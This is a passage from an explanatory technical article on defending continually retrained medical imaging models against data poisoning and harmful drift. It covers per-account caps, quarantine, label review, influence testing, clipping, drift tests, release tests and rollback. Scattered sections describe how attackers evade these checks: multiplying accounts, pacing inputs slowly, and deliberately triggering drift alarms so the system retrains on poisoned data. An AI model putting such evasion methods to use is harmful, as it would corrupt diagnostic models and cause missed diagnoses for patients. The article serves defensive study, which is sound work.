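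An example with a single feature shows why the zero point matters. Suppose healthy patients average −2 on the feature, patients with pneumonia average +2, and the classifier multiplies the feature by a learned weight w. Training on a case labelled "pneumonia" raises w if the feature is positive and lowers it if the feature is negative. If the filter accepts any case within 3 units of its class average, the attacker can submit a "pneumonia" case at −1 and lower w, which is the wrong direction. If the filter accepts only cases within 1.5 units, every accepted "pneumonia" case lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so even the attacker's cases raise w.

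The norm limit fails because it always accepts small inputs in any direction, and small steps add up. Tightening the limit slows the attack but also removes genuine cases. The centroid and slab filters do better partly because Wang and colleagues fitted them to clean data that the attacker could not alter, which makes them fixed references.

Experiments on breast-cancer measurements, film reviews and two sets of simple pictures broadly agreed with the theory. The slab filter was the strongest, and on some data it could block attacks while keeping 70 to 80 per cent of genuine cases. When attack inputs made up a tenth of the stream, error rates were usually lowest with filters that kept 70 or 90 per cent of genuine cases. Looser filters let in too many attack inputs, and tighter ones slowed learning. If its filter kept 70 per cent, the pneumonia model would lose 2,910 genuine X-rays a month,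 six times as many as in the worked example.

The difficulty of the task also mattered. Wang and colleagues proved that in a task with one informative feature, an attacker who adds one input for every ten genuine ones can cause errors on no more than 10 per cent of genuine cases. In another task with 10,000 features, where each genuine case gives the model information about only one of them, the same attacker can almost certainly make the model misclassify at least half of the first million cases. In the experiments, errors were likewise fewest on the nine-feature breast-cancer data and most frequent on film reviews. Medical images have many features but also a regular structure, and Wang and colleagues left neural networks to later work.

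### Limits per source and quarantine

A cap limits how many inputs from one source can enter an update. In the example, suppose the attacker has three accounts and the system accepts at most 20 inputs from each, so at most 60 crafted inputs remain. If the cap affects no genuine user, the attack share is 60 / 9,275, or 0.65 per cent. That would cut the shift in the stored mean described earlier by a factor of almost five. The cap does not depend on telling crafted inputs from genuine ones, which the detector in the example could not do.

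An attacker can get around the cap by opening more accounts. With 15 accounts, all 300 inputs fit under it. Koh and colleagues note that injecting data into some systems may be as easy as creating a user account. A cap is more useful if each account belongs to a verified clinician or hospital. But a hospital that sends 2,000 X-rays a month through one account would have 1,980 of them excluded under a cap of 20, so the operator would need a separate limit for large senders. Anyone who stole such a hospital's credentials could then use its higher limit. A cap also gives little protection to rare diseases, since 60 false cases of a rare lung infection would still outnumber 30 genuine ones.

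Quarantine means storing new inputs for a fixed period before they can enter an update. The delay gives the operator time to notice patterns that are invisible in a single image, such as a burst of near-identical files from new accounts. If an account turns out to be malicious, the operator can delete all its quarantined inputs before the model learns from them. A waiting period might have exposed the generated ransomware variants described earlier.

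An attacker who is willing to wait can spread the inputs over months. Quarantine also delays adaptation to real changes. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the quarantine lasts 90 days, the model will handle the new images badly for at least three months unless staff approve some of them early.

### Confirming the label

Having clinicians label the images stops attacks that depend on wrong pseudo-labels, because the attacker can no longer choose the label. Clinicians will also recognise images that are not X-rays, such as a photo of a beach. However, if reading an X-ray takes two minutes, labelling the 9,500 inputs that pass the detector each month takes 317 hours, about the working time of two full-time radiologists.

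Checking a random sample takes much less time than checking every input. A clinician can review 5 per cent of the 9,500 inputs in 16 hours, and that sample will contain about 14 of the 285 crafted ones. If a cap reduces the crafted inputs to 60, the expected number in the sample falls to three, and there is about a 5 per cent chance that it contains none. The review is useful only if the clinician can tell that something is wrong, but after finding a single suspicious image, the operator can check the rest of that account's submissions.

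In *CHILD*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can choose inputs for review more effectively. Their system had to detect skin and tissue images from categories absent from the training data, which is much harder than spotting a photograph. At a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the familiar images, the best automatic detector let through an average of 72.6 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The system then selected up to 5 per cent of inputs, mostly borderline cases, for clinicians to label with the correct category, and used these labels to adjust its scores for similar later images. This reduced the share of unfamiliar images let through to 60.3 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent when pseudo-labels replaced the clinicians' labels.

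The benefit varied widely. On one set of tissue images, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 51.3 to 22.4 per cent, but on one set of skin images it fell only from 75.7 to 73.7 per cent. Ye and colleagues simulated the clinicians with the correct answers from the data sets, so their reviewers never made a mistake. The system uses the scores of incoming images to identify borderline cases, so an attacker who sends many inputs might influence which ones a clinician sees, but the tests included no attacks.

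Correct labels do not rule out poisoning. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of the labelling oracle defence, a fast attack is still possible if enough correctly labelled inputs push the model in the wrong direction. They did not test the defence because they had no suitable labelling function for their data. The staged clinic visits described earlier would exploit the same weakness.

Confirmed outcomes, such as biopsy results, are harder for an attacker to influence, but retraining only on cases that have them would shift the data towards patients who were ill enough, or whose cases looked worrying enough, to receive further tests.

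### Testing a sample's effect on the model

Another check ignores what an input looks like and measures what it does to the model. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, called their version "reject on negative impact". It tests each candidate email in four steps:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the existing collection.
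2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50 test emails.
4. Repeat this five times and reject the candidate if the average harm is too large.

Nelson and colleagues designed the defence for the dictionary-word attack on SpamBayes described earlier. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while the most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced that number by 4.4. A threshold between those values caught every attack email without rejecting any ordinary ones. They described the experiment as preliminary.

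The clear separation depended partly on the tiny training set. One email among 21 can change a filter noticeably, but one X-ray among 10,000 would hardly change a neural network, and random variation between training runs could hide its effect. Five extra runs for each of 9,500 inputs would also mean 47,500 runs a month, even if all the inputs shared the same comparison models. Testing all the images from one account together would take fewer runs and produce a larger effect, but one poisoned image in a large hospital's batch could then go unnoticed.

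The method failed against attacks that aimed to block one particular future email, because the test emails contained nothing like it. An attacker who targets a rare disease would have the same advantage if the test cases included no patients with it. Inputs that seem harmless one at a time, like those in the preparation phase of the accumulative attack, could also pass the check.

### Limiting each sample's influence

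The last protection applies to inputs that have passed every check. Gradient clipping limits how strongly one case can pull on the model during a training step:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of the gradient)

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C, the maximum length the operator allows. Suppose that the gradients of the 9,215 genuine images each have a length of 1 and those of the 285 crafted images each have a length of 50. The crafted images' gradients have a combined length of 14,250, compared with 9,215 for the genuine images. If C is 1, the attacker's total falls to 285, or 3 per cent of the whole. Clipping stops attacks that rely on a few extreme cases, but it doesn't change the share of crafted images, and many moderate gradients in the same direction can still add up.

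Differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, combines clipping with random noise so that no single record can make much difference to the finished model. In its strictest form, it also limits the damage from poisoning:

average error with k poisoned records ≤ exp(kε) × average error without them

The constant ε measures how much one record can affect the model. If ε is 0.01 and the clean model is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 60 poisoned records can raise its average error to at most 9.1 per cent. For 285 records, the limit is 86 per cent, which is almost no guarantee. Capping the number of records per account would make the guarantee much more useful. Developers of deep networks commonly accept an ε of 1 or more, at which the formula gives no useful limit for either 60 or 285 records. The real damage could still be far below the limit. A smaller ε tightens the limit but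 requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate for everyone.

Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, is a more common way to limit the influence of individual cases. Koh and colleagues warn that strengthening it can make an attack worse. A heavily restricted model cannot fit a small group of poisoned cases separately, so those cases distort its predictions for other inputs. This is consistent with the regression experiments described earlier, in which the simpler attack hardly affected flexible models.

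### The 485 rejected patients

In the worked example, the detector rejects 485 genuine X-rays every month. It flags cases for being unusual, and the update may be most valuable for unusual patients. Losing 485 X-rays at random would matter little, because 9,215 others would remain.

Suppose that 200 of the 9,700 genuine patients have a rare form of pneumonia. A detector that rejects 100 of them and 385 of the other 9,500 still rejects 5 per cent of genuine patients overall. But the rare form now makes up 1.1 per cent of the accepted genuine cases instead of 2.1 per cent. Patients with the rare form may still look unusual in the next version of the model, so the detector may keep rejecting them.

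Medullary cancers make up 1 to 3 per cent of thyroid cancers and anaplastic cancers less than 1 per cent, according to *Enhancing the fairness of AI prediction models by Quasi-Pareto improvement*. A detector that rejected 5 per cent of thyroid cancers could exclude every case of both. Average accuracy might not reveal the loss, and 44 of the 48 studies counted in that paper reported results only for all patients together or for the most common type.

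Some medical detectors are tested on how well they flag minority classes as foreign. The benchmark in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), for example, leaves those classes out of the training data. This test is useful if the detector's job is to warn a doctor that a model has not learned a disease, but if a retraining loop uses the same detector to discard data, the model will never learn that disease.

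Detectors can also treat groups of patients differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) reports that existing detectors flagged images of darker skin as unlike the training data more readily than images of lighter skin, probably because that data contained few dark-skinned patients. *FairOD* (2020) describes how outlier detectors in general can flag people merely for belonging to a statistical minority. *Bias in medical AI* explains that a model trained on too few patients from a group tends to perform worse for that group. A gate that removes more of that group's data could therefore widen an existing gap even without an attacker.

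Checks on image quality can exclude the sickest patients. Radiographers often reject chest X-rays for poor positioning, and *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* notes that a patient's critical condition can cause this. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used abnormal test images that included X-rays with at least half of one lung absent. A filter that rejects such images would catch badly cropped files, but it might also reject X-rays of patients who have had a lung removed.

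*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* argues that developers should not exclude patients with rare diseases when building or evaluating AI systems. Sending flagged inputs to a clinician instead of deleting them would follow that advice. If the attacker sends unrelated images, the clinician receives 770 flagged inputs a month. Of these, 285 are unrelated images that the clinician can recognize at a glance, and 485 are genuine X-rays that take about 16 hours to read. If the attacker sends crafted images, only 15 of the 500 flagged inputs are poisoned. The review would then do little against the attack, but it could return the 485 genuine X-rays to the training data.

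## Monitoring, release tests and rollback

If poisoned data gets past the filters and into an update, the operator can still refuse to release the new version, or notice the damage later and restore an old one. Both require measuring whether the model has become worse. An operator can compare four things over time, though the most informative one is usually the last to become available.

| What the operator compares | When it is available | What it can miss |
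|---|---|---|
| Recent inputs with older ones | At once | Harmful inputs that look ordinary |
| Recent predictions with older ones | At once | Errors that cancel out, such as more missed cases and more false alarms |
| Predictions with clinicians' readings | Hours or days | Errors that clinicians accept |
| Predictions with confirmed outcomes | Weeks or months | Patients who never have a confirmatory test |

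The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1 per cent of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

De Almeida and colleagues suggest measuring a diagnostic model's agreement with clinicians by treating the model as a second reader and having clinicians label a small random sample of cases. Agreement is harder to measure if no radiologist reads the images. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses this possibility for the United Kingdom, points out that the usual audits of disagreements would disappear. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays the AI calls normal.

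Such an audit has to be large. Suppose a pneumonia model reads 10,000 X-rays a month, 1,000 of them from patients with pneumonia, and raises 900 false alarms. At 90 per cent sensitivity, it labels 8,200 X-rays normal, and 100 of these (1.2 per cent) are missed cases. If sensitivity falls to 80 per cent, the missed cases double to 200, or 2.4 per cent of the X-rays labelled normal. A radiologist who re-reads 200 of the X-rays labelled normal would expect to find two or three missed cases before the fall and about five after it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

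The choice of accuracy measure also matters, because the commonly reported AUROC can miss a fall in sensitivity. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* reports that adding 20 mg/dL to every reading from a glucose sensor hardly changed a risk model's AUROC but significantly reduced its sensitivity. A uniform shift can leave the ranking of patients intact while moving many of them across the fixed threshold for a warning.

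### One input-drift test, step by step

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical drift test for chest X-rays, which compares 200 reference images with 200 recent ones and needs no diagnoses.

1. A neural network turns each X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and a standard compression method reduces these to 64.
2. The program feeds the 64 numbers into 256 randomly chosen wave functions, which gives each image a list of 256 values, φ. The averages of these values can reveal a difference in the spread or shape of the data, even if the ordinary averages are equal.
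3. The program averages the lists within each group and calculates the squared distance between the two averages: statistic = ‖mean φ(reference) − mean φ(recent)‖². This approximates a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy.
4. It then shuffles the 400 images, splits them into two random groups of 200 and recalculates the statistic. It does this 999 times.
5. If b of the shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, then p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999). A p-value below 0.05 raises an alarm.

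The program raises an alarm if 12 shuffles match or exceed the real statistic (p = 0.013), but not if 200 do (p = 0.201). By design, about 5 per cent of tests raise an alarm when nothing has changed, so a weekly test would produce two or three false alarms a year.

The wave functions have a limited range, so an extremely strange image moves the average little more than a moderately strange one. The test therefore responds mainly to how many images have changed. If an attacker supplies 3 per cent of the inputs, a sample of 200 contains about six of the attacker's images, which may be too few to raise an alarm.

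### How often alarms matched a loss of accuracy

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of drift detection, on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The detector combined image features with the predictions of a model that recognises 14 findings. It detected the first wave of COVID-19, after a delay, and also the end of the wave. The model's average AUROC stayed about the same throughout, so an operator who retrained at each alarm would have done so without a clear drop in this measure.

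Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially. With samples of 4,000 images, the detector raised an alarm when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5 per cent of the sample, but for patients over 65 it took 30 per cent. An increase in male patients had to reach 40 per cent. With 500 images, the p-value for the increase in male patients never fell below 0.1. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Crafted inputs that resemble ordinary patients could be just as hard to detect.

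*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death within two weeks. The study's detector compared the model's predictions over time and picked up changes in the use of two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Both changes came with lower accuracy for some patients, including a 0.12 fall in AUROC for respiratory diseases. The detector did not flag a switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals. It found no overall shift for the pandemic period, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave.

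Alarms tracked accuracy more closely in an older test, *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*. Sudden changes in X-ray manufacturer, patient age or hospital department all raised alarms, and the AUROC fell each time. Another older study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, simulated 100 images a day for 60 days. Its monitor detected when other kinds of X-ray, or X-rays of children, replaced the adult chest X-rays, which suggests that a large number of unrelated inputs would be relatively easy to notice.

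Badea and colleagues most directly distinguished detectable changes from harmful ones. They altered brightness, blur, rotation and seven other properties of the images, each at three strengths, and tested two models on all 30 versions. A test on image features raised an alarm in 58 of the 60 cases, and a similar test on the models' outputs raised one in 52 per cent. The models' calibration (how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) worsened in 38 cases and improved in 22. At least 20 of the 58 alarms on image features therefore came with better calibration, although other measures of accuracy may have worsened.

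Badea and colleagues also changed the models' internal features in six ways that could not affect any output. The feature test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did. The two models performed poorly on these images even before the changes, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better networks showed the same pattern. When they shifted the outputs of those two networks directly, the output test caught all four of the larger shifts and the feature test caught none.

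| Change | Signal without labels | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First COVID-19 wave, chest X-rays | Alarm, with a delay | Average AUROC stable |
| Different use of BNP and D-dimer tests | Alarm | Lower for some patient groups |
| New manufacturer, age group or department | Alarm each time | AUROC lower each time |
| Glucose readings 20 mg/dL too high | Large change in inputs | Lower sensitivity, similar AUROC |
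| 30 altered versions of chest X-rays, two models | 58 alarms in 60 tests | Calibration worse in 38, better in 22 |
| Six internal changes with no effect on outputs | Six alarms in six tests | None |

These results cannot be averaged into one success rate, because the researchers chose which changes to test and measured accuracy in different ways. But they show that an alarm about changed inputs is, on its own, weak evidence of harm. Newer detectors are designed to respond only to harmful changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) introduces one for models that use tabular data, but it still raised false alarms on a minority of harmless changes. The paper describes this as the realistic limit for a monitor that compares features without access to the correct answers.

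Monitoring the errors themselves avoids this problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's expected loss over time with its loss under normal conditions and limits the probability of a false alarm. In medicine, this monitoring would still need enough reliable diagnoses.

### When an alarm starts the retraining

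In Subasri and colleagues' simulation, an alarm automatically triggered retraining. The best settings were a test on 1,000 patient encounters, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and retraining on the previous 60 days of data, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The reported AUROC gain over a locked model during the pandemic was 0.44, which looks implausibly large. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored 0.56 or lower, close to guessing.

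If a system responds to a drift alarm by updating on its most recent data, an attacker could exploit this rule, because that data includes the inputs that raised the alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes the general weakness, which is that a learner adapts to an attacker's data when it mistakes that data for a genuine change. Attackers can also act during a real change and make the learner adapt too little or too much.

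For example, the pneumonia model might receive 9,700 genuine X-rays a month, about 323 a day. An attacker who sends 600 poisoned images in two days supplies 48 per cent of the inputs on those days, enough to make an alarm likely. If the system retrains on the last 60 days, poisoned images make up 3 per cent of the update data (600 of 20,000). If it retrains on only the last seven days to adapt faster, they make up 21 per cent (600 of 2,863). Setting off the alarm also lets the attacker choose when the update happens instead of guessing the retraining schedule.

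The attacker would still need labels that support the attack, and the recorded deaths used in this study are less likely to do so than pseudo-labels. Subasri and colleagues also found that retraining on all encounters worked better than retraining only on those the model had predicted correctly. That approach is reasonable for unpoisoned data, but it would also include poisoned cases that the model gets wrong.

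A safer rule is for a drift alarm to pause updates and start a check of the model's accuracy on verified cases. The system would retrain only if the check showed that accuracy had fallen. Kore and colleagues similarly recommend using drift alarms to decide when to get new labels and re-evaluate the model. An attacker could still trigger repeated alarms to delay useful updates, but delay does less harm than training on the attacker's data.

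Attackers may also try to avoid triggering an alarm. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warns that attackers can manipulate drift detectors, most of which treat drift as unrelated to the model they protect. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), on security software, describes injected data that makes a detector miss a change. A monitor that compares each month only with a recent one is vulnerable to a slow attack, as is the moving reference in the stored-mean example. Also comparing each month with a fixed, verified period would reveal the accumulated change.

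### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

An investigator can start by running the old and new versions on the same recent, verified cases. If the old version still detects 90 per cent of pneumonias and the new one detects 84 per cent, the update caused the drop. If both detect 84 per cent, the more likely cause is a change in the patients or the images, possibly including tampering before the images reach the model.

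Falling performance may also have an innocent cause, such as a change in how common the predicted outcome is. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, on a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, identifies this as one of the two main causes of drift. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a model used nationally by the same health system declined over time in positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are correct. A model with sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent each has a positive predictive value of 50 per cent if a tenth of patients have the disease. If only a twentieth have it, the value falls to 32 per cent, although the model itself is no worse.

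If the update is responsible, the investigator can look at where its data came from. An epidemic affects many hospitals and patients, whereas an attack may come from a few accounts. Recalculating the drift statistic with one source left out at a time would show whether the alarm depends on any single source. But a new scanner at one clinic also produces a concentrated change, so the investigator would need to check equipment records before blaming the account holder. An attacker with many accounts would produce a less concentrated change, which this test could miss.

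A burst of unusual inputs just before a scheduled update is more suspicious if nothing else explains it. Genuine changes usually leave traces elsewhere, such as an installation date, a new laboratory test or a rise in hospital admissions. The timing would also fit Wang and Chaudhuri's result that late items do the most damage in many settings.

Replay tests whether suspect data caused a drop in performance. The investigator returns to the last good version and repeats the update without that data. In a hypothetical case, the released update has a sensitivity of 84 per cent, and removing 300 inputs from three suspect accounts raises it to 89.5 per cent. The investigator also needs a comparison, because neural networks vary between training runs. If repeated runs that each leave out 300 random inputs give between 83.5 and 84.5 per cent, the suspect inputs very probably caused the loss. They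 may still not be malicious, since a broken scanner or a mislabelled folder could have the same effect.

Replay is possible only if the operator keeps the inputs, labels, training order and software settings, which may conflict with privacy rules on deleting patient data. If the attack lasted several rounds, the poisoned model may have given wrong pseudo-labels to genuine X-rays, so the replay must replace those labels as well as remove the attacker's inputs.

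### How many cases a release test needs

A release test runs on a reference test set of verified cases, which must contain enough patients with the disease to measure sensitivity precisely. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a result, is

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

where s is the sensitivity and n is the number of patients with the disease. At 90 per cent sensitivity, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 positive cases and 2.1 points with 200. A fall of two points is therefore about the size of ordinary chance variation in the smaller set.

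Suppose a release test rejects an update only if its measured sensitivity is significantly below 90 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a version whose true sensitivity is still 90 per cent. If true sensitivity has fallen to 88 per cent, the test detects the loss about a quarter of the time with 200 positive cases and nearly two-thirds of the time with 1,000. It needs about 2,100 positive cases to detect the loss 90 per cent of the time. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, getting that many cases requires about 21,000 verified X-rays.

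The operator can learn more from the same cases by running both versions on them and counting only the cases on which they disagree. With 1,000 positive cases, the new version might miss 30 that the old one found and find 10 that the old one missed. Equally good versions would rarely differ that much by chance. With 200 positive cases, the same proportions give six and two, and equally good versions would show a difference at least that large in the old version's favour about 14 per cent of the time.

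When there are few test cases, a rule that releases an update unless the test shows a loss of performance favours the attacker. Requiring evidence that any loss is below a set margin would instead block most updates. Showing that sensitivity is no more than one percentage point below 90 per cent would take about 2,400 positive cases, even if the update scored exactly 90 per cent on the test.

An average can also hide a model's complete failure to detect a rare disease. If four of the 200 positive cases are a rare form of pneumonia and the new version misses all four, those misses lower overall sensitivity by at most two percentage points. The operator needs to test important groups separately, with enough cases in each.

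A reference test set also goes out of date. A set assembled two years ago has no images from a scanner installed last month, so an update that handles the new scanner better could fail the test for doing slightly worse on the old ones. The operator can add recent cases, but should take them from verified patient records, not from whatever arrived at the endpoint.

### How small losses add up

A limit on how much sensitivity a model may lose at each update doesn't necessarily limit the total loss. If each version may be one point less sensitive than the previous one, 12 updates can take sensitivity from 90 to 78 per cent. If each version may be one point less sensitive than the original, sensitivity cannot fall below 89 per cent. With monthly updates and 100 pneumonia patients a month, the first rule permits 78 additional missed cases over the year (1 + 2 + … + 12), and the second permits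 12.

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can happen when each new treatment only has to be about as good as the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for medical models. A manufacturer repeatedly proposed updates, and an automatic policy approved or rejected them. An approved update could be up to five points worse in sensitivity or specificity, provided it was better in the other.

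In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse in one measure and 1.25 points better in the other. The manufacturer alternated which measure got worse, and eventually both declined. In another, the proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end.

| Approval policy | Proposals that slowly worsen | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
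|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented bio-creep there but did badly in the second simulation, because the model could lose improvements made since the original. A model that had improved from 90 to 95 per cent could fall to 89 in one update and still be within one point of the original. Checking against both the original and the previous version, as US guidance recommends, would still allow the same fall in six one-point steps. Comparing with every approved version avoids both bio-creep and the loss of later improvements.

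The limit on total errors is needed because the chance of approving at least one bad update grows with repeated testing. If each of 12 bad updates has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent. However, the stricter policy can reduce sensitivity when updates are good. In a simulation of large, real improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3 per cent under this policy, compared with 79.0 per cent when the manufacturer could release every update.

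Feng and colleagues allowed the manufacturer to propose any update, including harmful ones, so their results apply to poisoned updates as long as nobody tampers with the test data, although they didn't simulate an attacker. They assumed that the test data represented current patients and, in most simulations, that the patient population did not change. When they made the ranking of the models change over time, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model that was never updated. Their follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), presents policies for changing populations.

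Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could examine a model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. For a model at risk of poisoning, the experts would also need the power to restore an earlier version, because a release test can only reject the next update.

### Shadow running and staged release

Before clinicians see an update's predictions, the operator can test the update on real patients alongside the version in use, in a silent trial (also called shadow running). *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes silent trials for new models and explains that their length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. With 1,000 pneumonias a month, a trial could collect 200 positive cases in about six days, plus the time needed to confirm the diagnoses. A trial of a model that predicts death within six months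 would take at least six months.

Shadow running can reveal problems that an old reference test set misses, such as poor results on a new scanner. Clinicians can focus on cases where the current and new versions disagree. But shadow running uses live inputs, so an attacker may be able to send cases that make the new version look good. The operator should count only results from patients with a verified identity and diagnosis.

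In a staged release, the operator gives the update to one hospital first and to others later. *State of the AI*, a paper on AI that a radiology department developed for its own use, recommends monitoring in every phase and treats monitoring after full release as essential. Suppose ten hospitals each have 100 patients with pneumonia a month, and a poisoned update lowers sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent. If only one hospital receives the update in the first month, about 10 additional cases are missed instead of 100. With 100 positive cases, the standard error of the measured sensitivity is 3 percentage points, so the hospital would probably notice a ten-point fall but could easily miss a two-point one.

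### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback replaces the model in use with an earlier version, so the operator must store each version's parameters, decision thresholds and training record, and must know which version produced each prediction. According to *From model failure to system harm*, records of software updates and of adverse events are often not fully linked, which would make it hard to trace an injury to a poisoned version. De Almeida and colleagues add that several versions of the same model may be needed at once. The operator would then have to find out which were trained on the suspect data.

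The previous version is not always safe. In the example of 12 small losses, going back one update raises sensitivity only from 78 to 79 per cent. The operator has to return to a version from before the attack began, and replay can help find it. That version may lack useful changes, such as training on images from a new scanner, so the hospital might have to switch the model off for some patients until a clean update is ready.

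Restoring the model does not change decisions that doctors have already made. If the poisoned version's sensitivity was 80 instead of 90 per cent, it missed about 100 more of every 1,000 patients with pneumonia. To look for these patients, the hospital can run the restored version on all the X-rays that the poisoned one classified as normal and ask radiologists to re-read those it flags, though some patients may have recovered or died by then.

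The poisoned inputs also remain in storage. If the operator restores the old parameters but leaves the retraining loop running, the next update can learn from the same data and bring the damage back. Deleting the attacker's files removes only part of the contamination, because any wrong pseudo-labels and diagnoses from the bad version stay in the records of genuine patients. The operator may have updated alarm limits, reference samples or decision thresholds during the attack. Other models that trained on copies of the data need the same checks, because rolling back one model does not change the others.
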